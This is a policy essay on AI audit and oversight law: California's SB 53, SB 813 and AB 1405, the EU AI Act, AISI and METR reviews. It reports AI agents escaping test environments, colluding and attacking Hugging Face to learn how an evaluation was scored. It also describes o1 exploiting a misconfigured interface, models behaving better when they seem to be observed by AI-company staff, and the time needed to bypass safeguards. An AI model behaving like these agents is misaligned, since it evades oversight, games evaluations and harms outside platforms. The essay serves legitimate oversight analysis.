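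Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases, because no independent party has to verify what companies report. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, are more favourable and describe the law's requirements as "evidence-generating transparency measures". The two views are compatible, since a law can produce useful evidence for future rules and still be hard to enforce now.

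New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028. But if the auditors measure a company only against its own framework, they will miss whatever the framework omits. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry saw this weakness in railway audits.

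### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who audit AI. Neither makes a developer hire one.

SB 813 allows for both compliance audits and hazard-focused checks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as a compliance audit, one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The law also creates "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Such an organisation does not have to carry out compliance audits to qualify, so it could work solely on finding hazards.

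The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for these organisations. Each will then report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require these reports to include what the organisation found. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. A developer still has one reason to take part, because if someone sues it for harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

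Starting in January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bars anyone not registered with the state from selling or conducting a covered AI audit. A registered auditor may not audit a company in which it has an interest that would reasonably impair its independence, and may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version apparently lets them take one as soon as the audit ends.

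SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. But the organisation still depends on the company for repeat work. The California laws require none of the safeguards that made auditors more truthful in the Gujarat pollution trial, such as assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them.

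### What the European Union may demand

The European Commission has more power to examine a model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Three articles set out how:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and further information it needs to judge compliance.
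- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model and its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, these can include new safeguards, and the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

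The second ground in Article 92 allows the AI Office to investigate a danger even when the developer's paperwork is complete. None of the three state laws gives a public body a comparable power.

Most developers will deal with the Act through its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that signatories can use to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The fixed list prevents a company from leaving out one of the four because its own workshop missed it.

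The company still makes many of the judgements that determine whether a listed risk looks serious. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model. Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks in tests meant to measure what it could do, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, treating the model as able but unwilling. If a model completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 20 and refused 50, it would score 80 per cent with refusals counted as successes and 30 per cent with them counted as failures. It would cross a danger threshold of 50 per cent only under the first method.

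OpenAI chose the cautious rule, and Martino Lena thinks the choice is defensible. She objects that nothing obliges a company to acknowledge that it made a choice. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make value judgements, and to have each company explain its decision at every point. Officials could then compare companies, but they would still need a standard for judging an explanation inadequate.

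| Law | What an overseer can examine | Who starts the check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The published framework, compliance with it, and the company's own risk summaries and incident reports | The state |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compliance with state law, or the model's risks | The developer, by hiring an auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | The published framework and incident reports, from 2027 | The state |
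| Illinois SB 315 | The published framework and incident reports, with annual audits from 2028 | The state and the auditor |
| EU AI Act | The developer's documents and the model itself | The European Commission |

### Reviews that start from a danger

The best-known reviews of this kind have so far depended on the developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, picks severe dangers such as biological attacks and hacking, tests how much a model could contribute to them, and tries to defeat the model's safeguards. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a general way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but that this was getting harder. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six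 months later.

A documentation audit could not have produced either figure, because someone has to attack the safeguards to learn how long they last. Seven hours of expert work measures how hard the safeguards are to break, but it does not establish how many real attackers would give up.

AISI cannot require a company to show it a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and the company disagree. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Both decisions were the company's to make, though Lena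 accepts that it may have made them in good faith.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It started from three ways the model might cause a catastrophe: speeding up AI research dangerously, copying itself beyond its developer's control, or sabotaging work inside an AI company. OpenAI let METR see the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had developed the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve its report.

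METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed whether its Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage. Anthropic had judged the risk very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. The review was documentation-based because METR started from Anthropic's written argument. It was also hazard-focused because the report covered one danger and METR checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53 could have stopped after confirming that Anthropic had published what its framework promised.

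### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) repeatedly escaped the environments where developers were testing or training them. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Length News, 2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The committee's report adds that agents got into government systems.

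One of the attacks hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages during a hacking evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

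Developers had already named the main elements of this hazard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked hacking ability as a possible source of severe harm and listed "undermining safeguards" as a subject for further research. OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 describes a concrete case. During a hacking exercise, o1 found that its target had failed to start, then discovered a misconfigured interface on the system running the test and used it to get the answer another way. SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to cover the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" while the company uses it internally.

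So the hazard was documented, much as the hot duct was in the Nimrod's hazard log. The frameworks were less explicit about the danger that testing itself could pose to outsiders. They concentrated on what a model could do and when it was safe to release or use it, but these agents did the damage during the tests meant to find that out.

Whether either kind of oversight would have prevented the attacks depends on what the overseer examined. Suppose a framework commits a developer to running hacking tests in an isolated environment. A conformity auditor would ask for the test plan, the record of the network settings and the name of whoever approved them. If the settings left open a connection that should have been closed under the plan, a careful auditor could find it in the records without any theory of how agents behave. But if an agent got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, the records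 would match the plan, and checking them would not reveal the flaw.

A hazard-focused reviewer would ask what the agents could reach if they tried, and would let some of them try under close watch. This is a better way to find an unknown flaw, but a small trial could easily miss it. Suppose that one run in 1,000 finds a way out, and that the runs are independent. A reviewer who watches 100 runs has only a

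1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

chance of seeing an escape. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 per cent.

Agents that can exchange messages pose an even greater risk, because the first to escape can show the others how. The reviewer would do better to ask whether an escape sets off an alarm, who is watching, and how quickly they can stop every agent. Those questions would have exposed a serious weakness at a company that learned of its agents' attack after the victim had announced it. This judgement benefits from hindsight, since a reviewer with limited time in June 2026 might have focused on biological weapons instead.

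Incident reporting might also have warned other developers, but SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The definition covers loss of control over a model when this causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model's deception of its developer in some circumstances. It may not cover an agent that breaks into a company's database without hurting anyone.

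### Who should set the standard

California is considering much stronger powers. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations from four experts he had convened after the attacks. According to Random Length News, the experts want the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards. They also want independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a state power to order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Legislators could not introduce bills on these proposals until they returned on 7 December.

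Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several proposals on auditing and incident reporting. The state would license auditors, could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or lacked expertise, and would consider assigning auditors to companies. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the experts want them to report more kinds of incident to the state. Broadening the requirement may matter more than shortening the deadline, because the deadline applies only to incidents that must be reported.

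Eight days earlier, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had published a more cautious approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the reasoning behind SB 53. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. AI changes so fast that acting early could entrench rules that don't work, but waiting could leave people exposed. Ziosi and colleagues see the evidence generated by SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. They do not think the law is sufficient, and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it is told about serious incidents.

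The argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. It is weaker on verification, because "trust but verify" depends on someone being able to verify, and California still doesn't require verifiers. The report's contributors illustrate how small this field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

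The British committee puts less trust in developers. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers promised MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that MPs learned each company applies its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits and could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training or testing, and delay or stop a release.

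A regulator separate from AISI would need its own experts or would have to rely on the institute's, but developers might share more with a scientific body that cannot punish them. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Australia's parliamentary committee on AI would protect openness in another way, by stopping regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently.

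The Carnegie writers and the MPs therefore disagree mainly about how much a government should decide before it has good evidence. A regulator can make useful demands without settling what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. For instance, it could require every developer to show that it can detect and stop an escaped agent, and then test that claim. California's experts make a similar recommendation, that developers demonstrate they can shut down their models.

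The July attack also affects when reviewers should check a model, because a review of the finished model before release comes too late for agents that escape during testing or training. OpenAI published a paper in September 2026 on safety cases for training, which would bring the argument forward to the period when those agents were running. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release. A safety case for training covers an unfinished model, so its writers can describe the barriers around the model with some confidence but have to guess what the model will be able to do by the end of training. The case would need stopping points at which someone checks whether the guess still holds, and a regulator would need to be able to see the results before training ended.

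Outside review has wide support, at least in principle. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would embed outside evaluators in developers' offices, and that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* describes a November essay in which Amodei proposed that AI legislation include audits and independent evaluators. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement in 2027 under which independent experts could check how developers manage risk.

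Bogen, who led responsible AI work at Meta and is now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them. In a paper she co-wrote, she also warns that the industry's proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. A regulator that concentrates on the worst dangers deliberately accepts that it may miss some of those harms too, but the regulator should make that decision, not the industry.

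### Whether auditors could do the work

LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but it is not clear who would carry them out or how. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. He also said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people.

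The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work a review can involve. METR reported more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take a person nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, so METR used an AI model instead. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, this took about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the model came from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the free credits made them more favorable. But an investigator who needs the company's money and models cannot easily look into something the company would rather not have examined. A model from the same family might also overlook the same things as the model under investigation.

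Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either assess themselves or choose who assesses them. Such a body could remove the financial pressure, but it would not help with access unless the law also required developers to let evaluators in.

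Embedding evaluators in a company solves part of the access problem but creates other problems. Chiodo expects that people who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei has said that his company could redact sensitive or proprietary findings but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards thinks redaction will still be a political and commercial decision. However, the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that people far from the work may never learn which assumptions to question, and an evaluator who visits for a week has little chance of hearing about a badly isolated test.

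Models may also behave differently depending on who is evaluating them. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. This complicates the Australian committee's plan to give evaluators "employee-like access", because an evaluator who looks like an employee may see better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo would sample models when they do not expect to be watched. Steinhardt objects that reading random conversations cannot reveal a new problem before it happens.
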